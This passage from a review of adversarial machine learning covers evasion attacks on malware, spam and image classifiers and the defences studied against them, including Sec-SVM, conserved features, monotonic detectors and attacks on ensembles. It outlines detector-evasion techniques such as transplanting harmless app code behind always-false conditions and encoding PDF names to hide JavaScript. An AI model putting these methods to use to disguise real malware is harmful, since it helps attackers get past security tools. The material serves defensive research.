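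Spreading weight evenly made much less difference when the apps weren't altered specifically to evade the detector. The researchers ran about 1,500 malicious apps through DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles an app's code to protect it from copying. All the classifiers detected at least 90% of the scrambled apps, with Sec-SVM and the ensemble somewhat ahead of the standard detector.

Demontis and colleagues also tried a version of Sec-SVM that used only features from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, because an attacker can remove very little from that file. This version detected significantly less malware even without an attack.

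No choice of weights helps once the attacker can make enough changes. In one of the simulated attacks, the attacker added and removed features to match how often each one appears in harmless apps. After many changes, the malicious apps had nearly the same features as the harmless ones, so no classifier could have told them apart. The researchers attribute this weakness to the choice of features, so better training cannot fix it.

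### Dense models and dense attacks

Spreading the weight with tight bounds makes a classifier use more memory and time, and makes its decisions harder to explain. The bounds push weights towards the limits and leave few at zero, so the classifier can ignore few features. The extra memory and time matter for Drebin, which was meant to run on phones.

*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* proposes a compromise. It penalises a mixture of the sum of the absolute weights, which favours zeros, and the largest absolute weight, which favours evenness:

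(1 − ρ)(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) + ρ × largest |w_j|.

Raising ρ from near 0 towards 1 makes the weights more even but leaves fewer of them at zero. In tests on spam and malicious PDF files, the classifier that penalised only the largest weight held up best as the attacker changed more features. A classifier that combined this penalty with one favouring zero weights held up reasonably well while using far fewer weights.

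Those attacks were sparse. In the same paper, even weights do worse than an ordinary SVM's weights against dense attacks. To see the geometric reason, suppose a typical malicious input sits at (3, 1) on two numerical features, a typical legitimate one sits at (−3, −1), and the decision boundary passes through the origin. The first feature separates the classes three times as widely as the second. One classifier weights the two features equally, and the other weights them 3 to 1.

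| Weights | Score of the malicious input | Total change needed, sparse attack | Straight-line distance needed, dense attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 2.83 |
| 3, 1 | 10 | 3.33 | 3.16 |

A sparse attacker, who changes only a few features, needs a change equal to the score divided by the largest weight, so the classifier with even weights is harder to evade. A dense attacker, who makes small changes to many features, needs a change equal to the score divided by √(w₁² + w₂²), the length of the weight vector. An ordinary SVM penalises that length, so it is the better choice against a dense attack.

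A result from robust optimisation matches each kind of disturbance to a penalty. Penalising the largest weight is best if the total size of the changes is limited, and penalising the squared weights is best if the straight-line distance is limited. The experimental support for the second case is thin, because it comes from comparing scores on one image of a handwritten 9 altered to pass for an 8. For spam and malware, though, the first case is usually the relevant one.

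### Is evenness a good measure of security?

Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear spam filters, each on a different sample of 200 emails, and found almost no correlation between weight evenness and hardness of evasion. This suggests that designers can't use evenness, which is quick to compute, as a substitute for measuring hardness of evasion, which requires an attack on every malicious input.

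They suggest that evenness fails because it doesn't reflect the data. This fits the fraction above, in which the number of changes depends on both the largest weight and how far malicious inputs lie from the threshold. Evenness also doesn't reflect which changes an attacker can make. On the PDF data in *On Security and Sparsity*, where an attacker could add keywords but not remove them, the mixed penalty produced less even weights than an ordinary SVM but a more secure classifier.

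The near-zero correlation is compatible with the Android results. The 200 filters came from the same training method, so they may have differed little in evenness, and chance differences between samples could have hidden any effect. Sec-SVM changes the weights far more than a new sample of emails does. Still, the correlation shows that evenness is a poor guide for choosing between similar filters.

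In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) looked for a better quick measure of robustness. They computed how evenly the features contributed to the classification of a particular app, rather than how evenly the weights were spread. For a linear classifier, a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value, so features that the app lacks contribute zero. This matters for Android apps because each contains only a small fraction of all possible features.

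They compared five kinds of classifier, including Sec-SVM, on the Drebin data and on a newer collection of about 130,000 apps. Evenness of the contributions correlated strongly with robustness to sparse attacks. Evenness of the gradient, which in a linear classifier is the list of weights, was not a reliable guide to robustness. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues had found for spam.

One example is a malicious app from the Plankton family. In a non-linear SVM, the most influential feature accounted for 1.9% of the total contributions, and the attacker had to add 31 features to evade detection. In Sec-SVM, the top feature's share was 0.9%, and the attacker had to add 39. Sec-SVM was again the most robust of the five classifiers on both datasets, though it detected slightly fewer unaltered malicious apps. The attacks only added features, so the study doesn't show how well the measure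 works when attackers can also remove them.

### Choosing features by attacking them

Zhang and colleagues took the slower route and put the attack inside the design process. Designers often reduce a long list of features to a short one to save time. Ordinary selection keeps the features that give the best accuracy, which can make evasion easier, because a filter with a smaller vocabulary may need fewer altered words to fool it. Their method, adversarial feature selection, looks for the set of features with the highest value of

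accuracy + λ × hardness of evasion,

where λ sets how much security counts. The program divides hardness by the largest value among the candidates at each step, so that λ means the same for short and long lists.

In the earlier example, filter A scores 95% with a hardness of 0.95, and filter B scores 94% with a hardness of 2.0. Dividing the hardness values by 2.0 gives 0.475 and 1. Under the formula, filter B then scores higher for any λ above 0.02, so even a small weight on security favors dropping the sender. However, the formula assumes that the sender is as easy to change as a word. If spammers cannot forge the sender, dropping it is the wrong choice.

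There are too many possible feature sets to try them all, so the program adds one feature at a time. At each step, it tries adding each unused feature in turn, trains a classifier, attacks it, and keeps the feature that gives the best total. It can also start with all the features and remove them one at a time. Choosing 100 words out of 500 by addition means training and attacking about 45,000 candidate filters, each several times on different parts of the data. Designers can do this before the filter goes into use, so it does not slow the filter down.

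In the spam test, the researchers started from 500 words and built linear filters with 100 to 400 of them. They were willing to lose at most one percentage point of detection in the absence of an attack, so they set λ to 0.5. The two selection methods did not differ significantly on unaltered mail. Under attack, the adversarially selected filters detected significantly more spam in every comparison, both when the attacker knew the filter and when the attacker had trained a substitute on 500 emails. Even so, an attacker who could change 20 words evaded the filters almost every time in both cases.

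The PDF results were less clear. The researchers used a non-linear SVM on counts of 114 keywords and let the attacker add up to 50 keywords to a file. The new method did better on average, but results varied so much between runs that few differences were significant against an attacker with perfect knowledge. Against an attacker with a substitute model, the improvement was significant for sets of 23, 46 and 68 keywords once the attacker could add more than about three.

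Most of the selected PDF keywords were more frequent in malicious files than in legitimate ones. An attacker who can only add keywords can easily match a legitimate file that has many of some keyword, but cannot remove keywords to match one that has few. The method had therefore selected features that were hard to manipulate in the direction that helps an attacker, without an explicit rule for doing so. In this case the gain seems to have come as much from which features the classifier used as from how many. Zhang and colleagues suggest turning this into a simple rule for selecting features, which would remove the need to simulate attacks.

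### What happens with working apps

All these methods count changed features, which makes the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues a serious objection. Their program used transplanted code to defeat Sec-SVM, a hardened detector that caps each weight. How the program works explains why the cap gave so little protection.

The program begins with the 500 features that the detector associates most strongly with harmless apps. For each feature, it extracts the relevant code from up to five harmless apps that contain it, along with everything that code calls or needs for setup. It discards any piece that would look malicious on balance. To disguise a malicious app, it ranks the remaining pieces by how much each would lower that app's score, then adds them in order until the app passes.

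Each piece of transplanted code contains several features, and Sec-SVM limits the weight of each feature separately. Pierazzi and colleagues set this limit to 0.25. If a piece of code added 20 new features, each with the maximum weight toward a harmless classification, one transplant would lower the score by 5. The extra features needed to evade Sec-SVM were in code that the program was already transplanting.

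Demontis and colleagues had pointed out that ignoring code the app never runs is a possible defence. The program places the transplanted code behind a condition that is always false, so that code never runs. But the condition is designed to be hard to evaluate without running the app, so a tool that only reads the code cannot safely discard what follows. The program also avoids permissions that Android classes as dangerous and adds at most one new permission with each piece of code. In a more demanding version of the attack, the program kept adding code until the malicious apps scored well inside the range of harmless ones. That version also succeeded every time against both detectors.

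The same experiment suggests that spreading weight evenly can reduce detection more than slightly. Of 5,952 unaltered malicious apps in the test set, the standard detector caught 5,330, or 90%, and Sec-SVM caught 4,108, or 69%. The researchers had chosen the limit so that a summary measure of performance across all false-alarm rates fell by no more than 2%. Evidently, that measure can fall only a little while detection at the threshold in use falls a lot. This comparison is harsher on Sec-SVM than the one by Demontis and colleagues, who held false alarms at 1% for both detectors. Sec-SVM may have raised fewer false alarms here. The apps were also newer, dating from 2017 and 2018 instead of 2010 to 2012.

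Spammers had already used one action to change many features at once. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes how they began putting their text into attached pictures in 2006. This hid the words from text-only filters, however evenly those filters had spread their weights. Filter designers responded with software that read the text in pictures. Spammers then distorted the pictures, and designers turned to classifiers based on visual features. Image spam later declined, possibly in part because pictures took longer to make and more bandwidth to send.

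## When is one strong feature safer than many weak ones?

Spreading weight evenly over many features helps against sparse attacks but can hurt against dense ones. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple case in which a classifier that uses one feature withstands a dense attack, and every classifier with higher clean accuracy does worse under that attack.

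### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and Tsipras and colleagues set p at 0.95 in their example. Each of the d weak features is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on ηy, where η is small. If there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03, each weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time.

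Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise. The average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction. It classifies 99.9% of inputs correctly, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

Suppose the attacker can move every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. Moving all the weak features towards the wrong class shifts the centre of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The same attack moves the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses this feature alone is still right 95% of the time.

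Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer combination of the features escapes this problem. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then against an attacker who can move each feature by 2η or more,

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

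The proof depends on inputs for which the strong feature and the weak ones disagree. In unaltered data, these are the 5% of inputs for which the strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of disagreements. The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the other class, so they disagree with the strong feature in the 95% of cases where it is right. The classifier can't distinguish these disagreements from those in unaltered data, so it again follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time and is right on at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of all inputs. In the remaining 5% of cases, all the features indicate the wrong class. A classifier that chose the opposite class whenever all the features agreed would lose far more accuracy on unaltered data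 than it gained under attack.

Tsipras and colleagues showed that, for slightly larger η, an ordinary SVM relies mainly on the weak features and gets more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy against this attacker. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, so the classifier depends on the one strong feature and gets 95% on both measures. Using more features made a network harder to fool in Shah and colleagues' data because each feature separated the classes by a clear gap. In Tsipras and colleagues' data, the gap in each weak feature is tiny compared with its noise.

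Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in a linear classifier of handwritten fives and sevens. With ordinary training, the classifier gave weight even to pixels barely related to the label. It got 92% of unaltered test images right but only 15% after an attack that could change each pixel by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With adversarial training, it relied on a small number of informative pixels and got about 75% of the altered images right. (The paper reports 70% clean accuracy for this classifier, which must be an error, since robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.) Ordinary training restricted to a few of the most informative pixels produced an even more robust classifier. On CIFAR-10 photographs, adversarial training of a neural network raised robust accuracy from 0% to 42% and lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 80%.

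### A different attacker reverses the ranking

An attacker who can set one feature to any value defeats the single-feature classifier every time. The plain average does no better because its features have no upper or lower limit. The attacker can replace one value with −1,000 and outweigh all the others, which add up to about 300. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) point out in *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* that every linear classifier fails completely on bell-curve data once the attacker can rewrite a single feature.

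Filter B in the earlier spam example avoids this problem because each word contributes at most one vote. A designer can impose a similar limit on numerical features by clipping them, so that any value beyond 3 in either direction counts as 3. One rewritten feature can then change the total by at most 6. With the numbers above, the classifiers have these accuracies against different attackers:

| Attacker can | Strong feature alone | Plain average | Clipped average |
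|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 95% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Move every feature by 0.06 | 95% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Move the input a straight-line distance of 1.1 | 0% | 97% | 97% |
| Rewrite 1 feature | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Rewrite 10 features | 0% | 0% | 99% |

The strong feature is the best choice in only one row. The averages can be safer even against a dense attack if the attacker's budget is measured as straight-line distance. Reversing the strong feature takes a distance of just over 1, whereas moving 10,000 features by 0.06 each takes a distance of 6. But an attacker who can rewrite about 50 features reduces the clipped average's accuracy to chance.

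Delgosha and colleagues designed a defence for attackers who can rewrite up to k features. It multiplies each feature by its weight, discards the k largest and k smallest results, and adds up the rest. They proved that the truncated score of an altered input differs from the untruncated score of the original by at most 8k times the largest contribution of any one feature in the original. This guarantee is useful only if no feature contributes much of the score. Some of their examples have a sharp threshold, below which the defence removes the attack's effect completely when there are very many features, and above which no classifier does better than guessing. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) combines this kind of truncation with adversarial training and proves that the result is close to optimal for similar data.

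Whether one strong feature is safer than many weak ones depends on the attack budget and on how hard each feature is to change, so the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't show that one feature is safer in general. A designer has to compare how hard it is to reverse the strong feature with how hard it is to make the weak ones look like the other class. The same comparison applies to encrypted-traffic classifiers that use only packet direction.

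The proof doesn't require the changes to be small, either. It works for any attacker who can replace the weak features with a convincing set from the other class. Suppose spammers can copy the wording of legitimate mail but cannot forge the sender, which correctly indicates whether a message is spam 95% of the time. If someone could also disguise legitimate mail as spam, a filter that uses the words to reach 99% clean accuracy would have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. Spammers have no reason to do that, but the filter will still miss most of the disguised spam. Disguised spam usually looks like legitimate mail with a suspicious sender, so the filter can catch it only by flagging such legitimate mail too. If half of all mail is spam, the filter can catch at most 38% of the disguised spam, even if all its errors are on legitimate mail.

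### Features that malicious behaviour requires

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, call a feature conserved if changing it alone would stop a malicious file from working. They looked for such features in detectors of malicious PDF files, including SL2013 and Hidost, whose features record whether particular kinds of object appear at particular places in the file's structure. A feature that records a script which runs when the file opens is likely to be conserved, because many attacks need that script.

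Tong and colleagues found few conserved features, only 8 among the 6,087 features of SL2013 and 7 among the 961 of Hidost. Ordinary feature selection didn't reliably find them. When they used an ℓ1 penalty to reduce SL2013 to eight features, only three were conserved, and the resulting classifier was easy to evade. Some features predict malice well only because attackers haven't bothered to change them. Malicious PDFs often name no author, for example, but an attacker can easily add one.

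Tong and colleagues tested the detectors with EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a malicious PDF. It runs each variant in an isolated environment to check that it is still malicious, then changes the most promising ones further. EvadeML evaded the original SL2013 with 84 of 100 malicious files, but with none when the detector used only the eight conserved features.

A classifier with one feature, whether the file contains JavaScript, was also robust to EvadeML. But it raised false alarms on 4% of harmless files and missed 14% of malicious ones. At the same rate of false alarms, the classifier using the eight conserved features missed 11%. Tong and colleagues consider both classifiers impractical.

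They got better results by keeping all the features and using the conserved ones to make adversarial training more realistic. Their program simulates an attack by changing features one at a time to minimise

suspicion score + λ × size of the changes,

adds the altered examples to the training data, retrains the detector and repeats. In the new version, the simulated attacker can't touch the conserved features. Without that rule, the program can produce training examples that correspond to no working malware. The table shows how many of the 100 files EvadeML failed to disguise.

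| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 2 |
| Simulated attacks on any feature | 62 | 70 |
| Simulated attacks, conserved features fixed | 87 | 100 |
| Attacks by EvadeML itself | 96 | 98 |

Training a detector on EvadeML's output looks about as good as training it with the conserved features fixed, but it protected mainly against EvadeML. Against an attack that only adds features, most detectors trained on that output caught none of the altered files, while those trained with the conserved features fixed caught them all.

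Performance on unaltered files fell only slightly by the usual summary measure across all false-alarm rates, which stayed above 99.9% for SL2013 and at about 99.8% for Hidost. As with Sec-SVM, this measure does not capture the full loss, because both detectors caught less malware at very low false-alarm rates.

Relying on conserved features alone is risky because the software that extracts them can miss them. In a PDF, a name such as "JavaScript" can be written in character codes. PDF readers decode these, but the feature extractor of a third detector, PDFRate, did not. Tong and colleagues rewrote seven names this way, and a version of PDFRate that used only its four conserved features then caught none of the files, even though their malicious behaviour still required JavaScript. A version trained on all the features, with the conserved ones fixed during the simulated attacks, still caught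 98%.

### Detectors that additions cannot fool

Like the permissions of Android apps, many features of ordinary programs are easier to add than to remove. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a detector around this asymmetry. A classifier f is monotonic if

x ≤ x′ in every feature implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

If every feature is 1 when a suspicious property is present and 0 when it is absent, adding properties can never lower the suspicion score. An attacker who can only add properties therefore can't make a detected program undetected, however many they add. Adding good words would not help spam evade a filter of this kind, nor would adding the game text that fooled the Cylance product help malware evade a similar detector.

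The guarantee depends on choosing the right features. Incer and colleagues went through 13 categories and kept 8, at least in part. They dropped network addresses and data from the file header, which attackers can change freely. Some features needed redesigning:

- A trusted company's digital signature is hard to obtain but easy to remove, so the feature is 1 when the signature is missing.
- Counts became a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the program opened at least 32 files.
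- Attackers can easily switch between packers, tools that hide a program's contents, so one feature records whether the program used any packer.

This left about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features. The classifier was an ensemble of 1,000 boosted decision trees, each constrained to be monotonic.

Incer and colleagues tested the monotonic detector on 1.1 million programs collected between 2011 and 2014. They chose five dates, trained on 500,000 scans from before each date and tested on the next 40,000. On average, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. They describe the difference of about 13 percentage points as the cost of security.

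They recovered most of that loss by running both detectors and flagging a program if either one did. Both detectors needed stricter thresholds to keep the combined false alarm rate near 1%. In one test, the pair caught 73% of malware. The monotonic detector caught 56%, and an attacker limited to the permitted changes could not evade those detections. Only the ordinary detector caught the other 17%, and those detections had no such protection.

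Incer and colleagues proved their guarantee mathematically and did not attack the detector with altered malware. The guarantee covers only the changes that they judged easy. They acknowledge that an attacker could probably, with some work, find another way to do what an imported library does. Their detector's most-used feature was a reputation score based on how often a program had run on other people's computers. The trees used this score 415 times, almost twice as often as the next feature. This suggests that the guarantee depends heavily on reputation being hard to fake, although counting uses doesn't test how much the detector depended on the score.

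Microsoft has adopted monotonic models for malware detection, and notes that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade them. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies them to logs of what a program does as it runs. New lines in the log can raise the suspicion score but never lower it, so a program can't hide malicious activity by mixing in harmless activity.

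### Is the conflict inherent?

Both designs lost some clean accuracy, as expected from the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. In their model, the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the data itself, so it remains even with unlimited training examples. Researchers disagree about whether real data resemble the model.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image classes are well separated. They measured the distance between images from different classes in four standard datasets. Apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images, the closest pairs were at least three times as far apart as the usual limit on how far an attack can move an image. If classes are more than twice that limit apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to attacks within the limit.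 No such classifier exists in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, because its classes overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness in image classification is "not intrinsic" and blame current training methods.

Their proof shows that a good classifier exists, but not how to find it from a limited number of examples. On CIFAR-10, the most robust network they trained had 85% clean accuracy and 52% robust accuracy, while an ordinary network had 94% and 0%.

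*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) attributes much of the tradeoff to limited data. Adversarial training forces a model to fit small variations around each training example. With few examples, a model can fit these variations correctly and still become less accurate elsewhere. In one illustration, the true function is a staircase. A straight line through the training points follows the staircase's overall slope well, but a smooth curve that also fits the flat steps near those points strays far from the staircase where there are no data.

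Their remedy uses unlabelled data. They train an ordinary model, use it to label extra examples, and then train a robust model on everything. They proved that for linear regression without noise this removes the conflict. On CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images, it only narrowed it:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
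| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the loss of clean accuracy shrank as they added labelled examples. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy with small datasets and lowered it with large ones. The two findings may describe different parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite an analysis by Min and colleagues in which, if the attack is weak, the loss first grows with more data and then shrinks to nothing. The loss persists if the attack is strong enough to change the true label.

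In recent theory, too, the answer depends on the size of the attack. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, consider classifiers flexible enough to draw any boundary. If an attacker can move inputs by ε, the most robust boundary lies within a constant times ε of the most accurate one if that one is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners. They say the result of Tsipras and colleagues is about linear classifiers, but that theorem covers all classifiers. A more plausible reason the two results are compatible is that the attack in the older model is as large as the distance between the class centres in each weak feature. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves that, in a similar model, adding training examples whose useful feature is weaker than the attack raises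 clean accuracy on such examples but lowers robust accuracy.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) says the conflict remains "hard to handle" in practice. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) traces it to shortcuts and recommends features that cause the label, since these should stay predictive when conditions change. Conserved features are similar, because the malicious behaviour depends on them.

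The case for an inherent conflict is stronger for malware than for images. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured matter only if attackers must keep their changes small, and malware authors can often rewrite features outright. If they can copy the features of harmless programs, as the simulated attacker did with Android apps, more training data will not help. The 13 points that Incer and colleagues lost are one estimate of how much accuracy depended on features attackers could manipulate, although the monotonic constraint itself may have caused part of the loss.

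## Do ensembles withstand an attacker who targets the whole ensemble?

An ensemble might resist evasion because an input that fools one model may not fool the others. If an altered input has an independent 20% chance of fooling each of three models, it fools at least two about 10% of the time and all three less than 1% of the time.

In practice the chances are rarely independent. An attack transfers when an input built to fool one model also fools another, and models with similar designs and training data tend to share weaknesses. The ensembles of Shah and colleagues, whose members all relied on the same simplest feature, are an extreme case. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) found another by accident in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. Their ensemble had three ordinary image networks and picked one at random to answer each query. A basic attack faced a random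 network at every step, yet it still cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs from 92% to 2%. The three networks had the same architecture, and the same altered images fooled all of them.

Even when attacks don't transfer between models, an attacker who knows about the ensemble can search for a single change that fools the combined classifier.

### Attacking an average or a vote

Let g_m(x) be the score that member m gives to an input, positive if the member considers it malicious. Against an ensemble that averages the scores of M members, the attacker looks for a change δ, within the attack budget, that makes

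(g₁(x + δ) + … + g_M(x + δ)) / M < 0.

Against a majority vote, the attacker needs

(number of members with g_m(x + δ) < 0) > M/2.

The average is itself a score, so the attacker can search for δ as if the ensemble were a single model. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It moves every feature a little in the direction that most helps the attacker, pulls back any feature that has exceeded the budget, and repeats.

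A vote is harder to search, because the count stays the same until some member crosses its decision boundary, so a small step usually reveals nothing. The attacker can replace each vote with a smooth curve,

1 / (1 + e^(−g_m(x)/τ)),

which comes close to a yes-or-no vote when τ is small. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, used τ = 0.1. With τ = 1 the same curve gives the member's estimated probability that the input is malicious, and many ensembles average those probabilities instead of the raw scores.

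These rules can give different results, for example when three members each give a malicious file a score of 1 and the attacker finds a change that lowers only the third member's score.

| Third member's score | Average score | Average probability | Votes for "malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 73% | 3 of 3 |
| −2.5 | −0.17 | 51% | 2 of 3 |
| −5 | −1.00 | 49% | 2 of 3 |

Fooling one member badly enough defeats either kind of average, while the vote holds until a second member is also fooled. Yet when Yu and colleagues tested image ensembles, voting usually gave the lowest robust accuracy and averaging raw scores the highest, even though fooling two or three of eight members was often enough to defeat an average and defeating a vote required four. A plausible reason is that a vote ignores confidence. The attacker only has to push half the members just across their boundaries, and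 high confidence from the other members can't offset this.

### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They attacked two published combinations and a third of their own, with full knowledge of how each worked.

One of the published combinations, feature squeezing, classifies an image three times: as it is, with fewer colours, and with each pixel replaced by the median of its neighbourhood to smooth the image. If the three predictions differ too much, it rejects the image as an attack. Its designers paired the two treatments because reducing the colours wipes out the small changes that a dense attack spreads across the image, while smoothing removes the isolated pixels that a sparse attack alters. In their tests on handwritten digits, the detector told altered images from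 unaltered ones with 99.74% accuracy. A simplified version later scored 98.8% on digits and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 against stronger attacks. None of those attacks took the defence into account.

He and colleagues used an optimiser to minimise

(size of the change)² + c × (penalty until the image is misclassified),

where the size is the straight-line distance and c sets the balance between the two terms. The optimiser followed the gradients for the original and the smoothed image together. The version with fewer colours has no useful gradient, since rounding hides small changes, so the researchers just checked whether each candidate image happened to get past it. They evaded the detector with every image they tried.

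On digits, the average change needed to fool the classifier was 1.38 without a defence, 3.86 against colour reduction alone and 4.76 against the combination. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.21, 0.95 and 0.60. The combination was easier to beat than colour reduction alone on CIFAR-10, which is odd because an image that gets past the combination must produce nearly the same wrong prediction with fewer colours, so it should usually defeat colour reduction too. The attack on colour reduction alone had probably missed smaller changes that would have worked.

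The other published combination had one general network and two specialists for each class. One specialist could output only the classes that attacks most often confused with that class, and the other could output only the remaining classes. The designers assumed that no attack could fool all the relevant networks at once, so disagreement among them would expose it. He et al. tested the combination only on digits, because the CIFAR-10 version had low accuracy even without an attack. For each image, they picked a wrong digit at random and minimised the sum of the penalties from every network that could output it. The networks voted unanimously for the chosen digit every time, with an average change of 2.50.

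He et al. built their own ensemble from three independently designed detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. An attacker therefore has to keep all three suspicion scores below the threshold. Combining the detectors raised the average change needed to fool them on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to only 0.18. Images built to fool one detector often fooled another, at rates from 18% to 96%. One of the three missed more than 90% of the images aimed at either of the others, so it can't have added much.

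All three combinations increased the change needed to evade them, and feature squeezing more than tripled it on digits. That could matter to an attacker who can make only small changes. However, He et al. judged that the changes needed were still small, and nothing in their results suggests that weak defences reinforce one another.

### Training members to disagree

Later designers trained the members together so that attacks would not transfer between them. ADP, short for adaptive diversity promoting, dates from 2019 and rewards members for disagreeing about the wrong answers. All members should agree that a picture shows a cat, but if one considers "dog" the next most likely answer, another should prefer "truck". A change that pushes the first member towards "dog" should then do little to the second. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, give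 the measure of disagreement. Take each member's probabilities for the wrong classes, scale the list to length 1, and compute the determinant of the table of similarities between the lists. For two members this comes to

1 − cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between their lists. It is 0 if both spread their doubts in the same proportions and 1 if they have no wrong class in common.

Two related methods, GAL and TRS, change the gradients that attackers follow. Both train an ensemble's members so that their gradients point in different directions, and TRS also makes the gradients smoother. DVERGE (2020) gives the members different weaknesses more directly, by training each one on inputs altered to fool the others.

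Dbouk and Shanbhag, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, recount how Tramèr and colleagues (2020) soon defeated ADP, along with twelve other defences published at leading conferences. Most of the designers had already tested their defences against attacks they considered adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues succeeded by tailoring the attack to each defence instead of reusing one that had beaten an earlier defence.

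Yu and colleagues then built MORA, an attack for ensembles in general. They identified two reasons why PGD works poorly against ensembles. First, when an ensemble averages probabilities, a member that gives its answer a probability of 99.99% contributes almost no gradient, because a small change to the image barely changes that probability. Second, members trained to have different gradients push the search in different directions, so their gradients partly cancel.

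MORA therefore uses the raw scores behind the probabilities and weights the members by how much they matter at that moment:

weight of member m = change in the ensemble's lead / change in member m's lead,

where the lead is the score of the right answer minus that of its closest rival. With two classes and averaged probabilities, the weight is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the member's probability for the right answer. A member at 60% counts about 24 times as much as one at 99%, so the attack concentrates on members that are close to giving way. Once a member is wrong, its weight drops to zero. In practice Yu and colleagues flattened the curve so that confident members kept some influence. Against a three-member ADP ensemble, switching to raw scores mattered most. It cut robust accuracy from 4.1% to 0.7%, and later refinements brought it to 0.3%.

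The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ensembles that average probabilities. The budget is the maximum change allowed to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. AutoAttack is a widely used package of standard attacks. The first-reported figures are the designers' own, except for TRS, which Yu and colleagues retrained.

| Ensemble | First reported, 0.01 | AutoAttack, 0.01 | MORA, 0.01 | MORA, 0.02 |
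|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 members | 29.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| ADP, 8 members | 20.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GAL, 8 members | 56.3% | 37.5% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| TRS, 8 members | 23.6% | 16.5% | 15.6% | 1.0% |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 47.4% | 30.6% | 25.3% | 0.8% |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 59.6% | 56.7% | 55.6% | 16.9% |

Yu and colleagues tested four training methods, three ensemble sizes and three ways of combining the members. At a budget of 0.02, 27 of the 36 resulting ensembles had a robust accuracy of 2% or less. At 0.03, close to the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, none reached 5%.

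Much of the overstatement arose because the designers had tested with weak attacks. AutoAttack alone cut the small ADP ensemble's robust accuracy from 29% to 1%, leaving little for MORA to remove. MORA made more difference against GAL, lowering robust accuracy by a further 10 points.

DVERGE with eight members is the exception, keeping between 11% and 23% accuracy at a budget of 0.02, depending on how the members are combined. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its training on altered inputs, which resembles adversarial training and takes about five times as much computation as training ADP. Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked three DVERGE members separately. The members were still right about 87% of the time on images altered to fool one of the others, but almost never on images altered to fool themselves, so the training had largely stopped attacks from transferring between members. The three-member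 ensemble still fell to 0.8% in the table, because an attacker who targets all the members at once doesn't need an attack on one to work on the others.

### Picking a member at random

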